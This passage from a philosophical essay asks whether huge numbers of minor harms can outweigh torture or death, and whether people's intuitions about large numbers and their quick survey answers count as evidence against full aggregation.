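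Pummer grants that we can't imagine very large numbers but thinks we can work out what we would feel if we could. Two years of torture seems worse than four years of hangnail pain, worse than eight, and so on up to 128 years, which we can picture as 128 people with a year of hangnails each. If some larger number would eventually change our minds, we should become a little less confident as the number rises towards it, but Pummer finds that many people don't.

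I am not sure that our confidence would have to fall so early. I am as certain that a lorry weighs more than a thousand feathers as I am that it weighs more than ten, but enough feathers would still outweigh it. Likewise, a full aggregator would expect people to be just as sure about ten stadiums as about one, since the people in ten stadiums lose only about 14 months in total. This reply is weaker against Pummer's example than against ours, because 128 years of hangnails is already much longer than two years of torture. Still, nobody knows how far away the tipping point would be.

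Pummer also considers an argument in the other direction. Perhaps we are confident that 10,000 hangnails are worse than one second of torture, that 20,000 are worse than two seconds, and so on, however long the torture lasts. Pummer replies that many people do lose confidence once the torture lasts for minutes or hours, so they must care about how much one person suffers as well as the ratio of hangnails to seconds. But a minute of torture corresponds to 600,000 people with hangnails, so a sceptic can say that people lose confidence because they can't grasp such large numbers intuitively.

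Those who distrust our intuitions about large numbers can point to evidence that people respond poorly to them. The blog post *Scope Insensitivity* describes a study in which the supposed risk of death from drinking water rose 600-fold, but the amount people would pay to avoid it rose only from $3.78 to $15.23. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* fairly responds that such studies compare more and fewer cases of the same harm, so they don't show that people misjudge many mild harms against one grave harm. Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, also considers this evidence and finds the case for distrusting our intuitions unconvincing. But someone who hardly notices the difference between one death and 600 probably won't notice the difference between 50,000 delays and 30 million. This mistake would also favour the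 person who dies, since only the crowd's side of the comparison involves a large number.

It is less clear that insensitivity to large numbers would lead anyone to say that no number of cured cysts could outweigh ten lives. Voorhoeve considers this explanation, drawing on work by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll, who suggest that we may not feel much difference between saving 87 people and saving 88. For this to explain the answer, the felt importance of curing cysts would have to approach a ceiling as the number of cysts grew. Research suggests that our sense of number is roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase feels like a step of the same size, and there is no ceiling. Our sense of number also seems to change with schooling. Kindergartners asked to place 3 on a line from 0 to 10 put it in the middle, while fourth-graders put it about where it belongs.

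But someone with a logarithmic sense of number might understandably still say "no number", because the number they would have to give is so large. Suppose a death feels 20 times as bad as ten delays, and each tenfold increase in the number of delays adds as much felt badness as the first ten did. It would then take 10^20 delays to feel as bad as the death, which is more than ten billion times the world's population.

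The sceptics' argument could also weaken part of the case for full aggregation. Norcross's series compares huge groups with even larger ones, and if we can't picture 30 million people, we can't picture 400 million either. His defenders can argue for each step using small numbers, but they then need the independence premise to extend the result to the huge groups.

### Whether quick answers are evidence

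Many moral philosophers use a method that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. We start with the judgments about particular cases that we hold confidently after reflection, look for principles that explain them, and revise either the judgments or the principles when they conflict. Under this method, if most people firmly believe that no number of nail infections can outweigh a death, that is a reason to doubt full aggregation, but not a decisive one, because the judgment may be what needs revising.

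The judgments have to be considered ones, though, and the British respondents took about six minutes on average to finish the survey. They could not discuss their answers, and earlier researchers found that discussion can change what people say. None of the four surveys took people through Norcross's series and asked which of their answers they would give up. The philosophers in Rüger's survey had probably thought about the question for longer, and they almost unanimously refused to trade a life for headaches. But many of the philosophers who have argued most carefully about such cases, including Norcross and Broome, disagree with them.

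Public opinion also matters to governments whether or not it is right. Health services spend public money in the public's name, and Luptakova and Voorhoeve think the services' legitimacy depends partly on whether people find their principles reasonable. Only 12 percent of the British respondents answered in line with the principles that health services most commonly use. However, the public also lives with roads where faster journeys lead to more deaths, and few people call that illegitimate.

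Voorhoeve proposes two ways to test whether people refuse to add up headaches because of a faulty sense of number. One is to also ask them whether they may spare themselves a harm rather than save a stranger's life. If they refuse because they think nobody may put a headache before a life, as in Voorhoeve's theory, their answers to the two questions should match. There would be no reason to expect this if the cause were a faulty sense of number.

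The other test is whether people's preferences form the kind of cycle that Voorhoeve's theory produces when the options are a death, many cases of paraplegia and a vast number of lost fingers. Someone who simply feels that each further ailment matters less would give each option a fixed value, and so would rank the three without a cycle. The British survey couldn't detect a cycle because it had only two questions, both about the fatal disorder.
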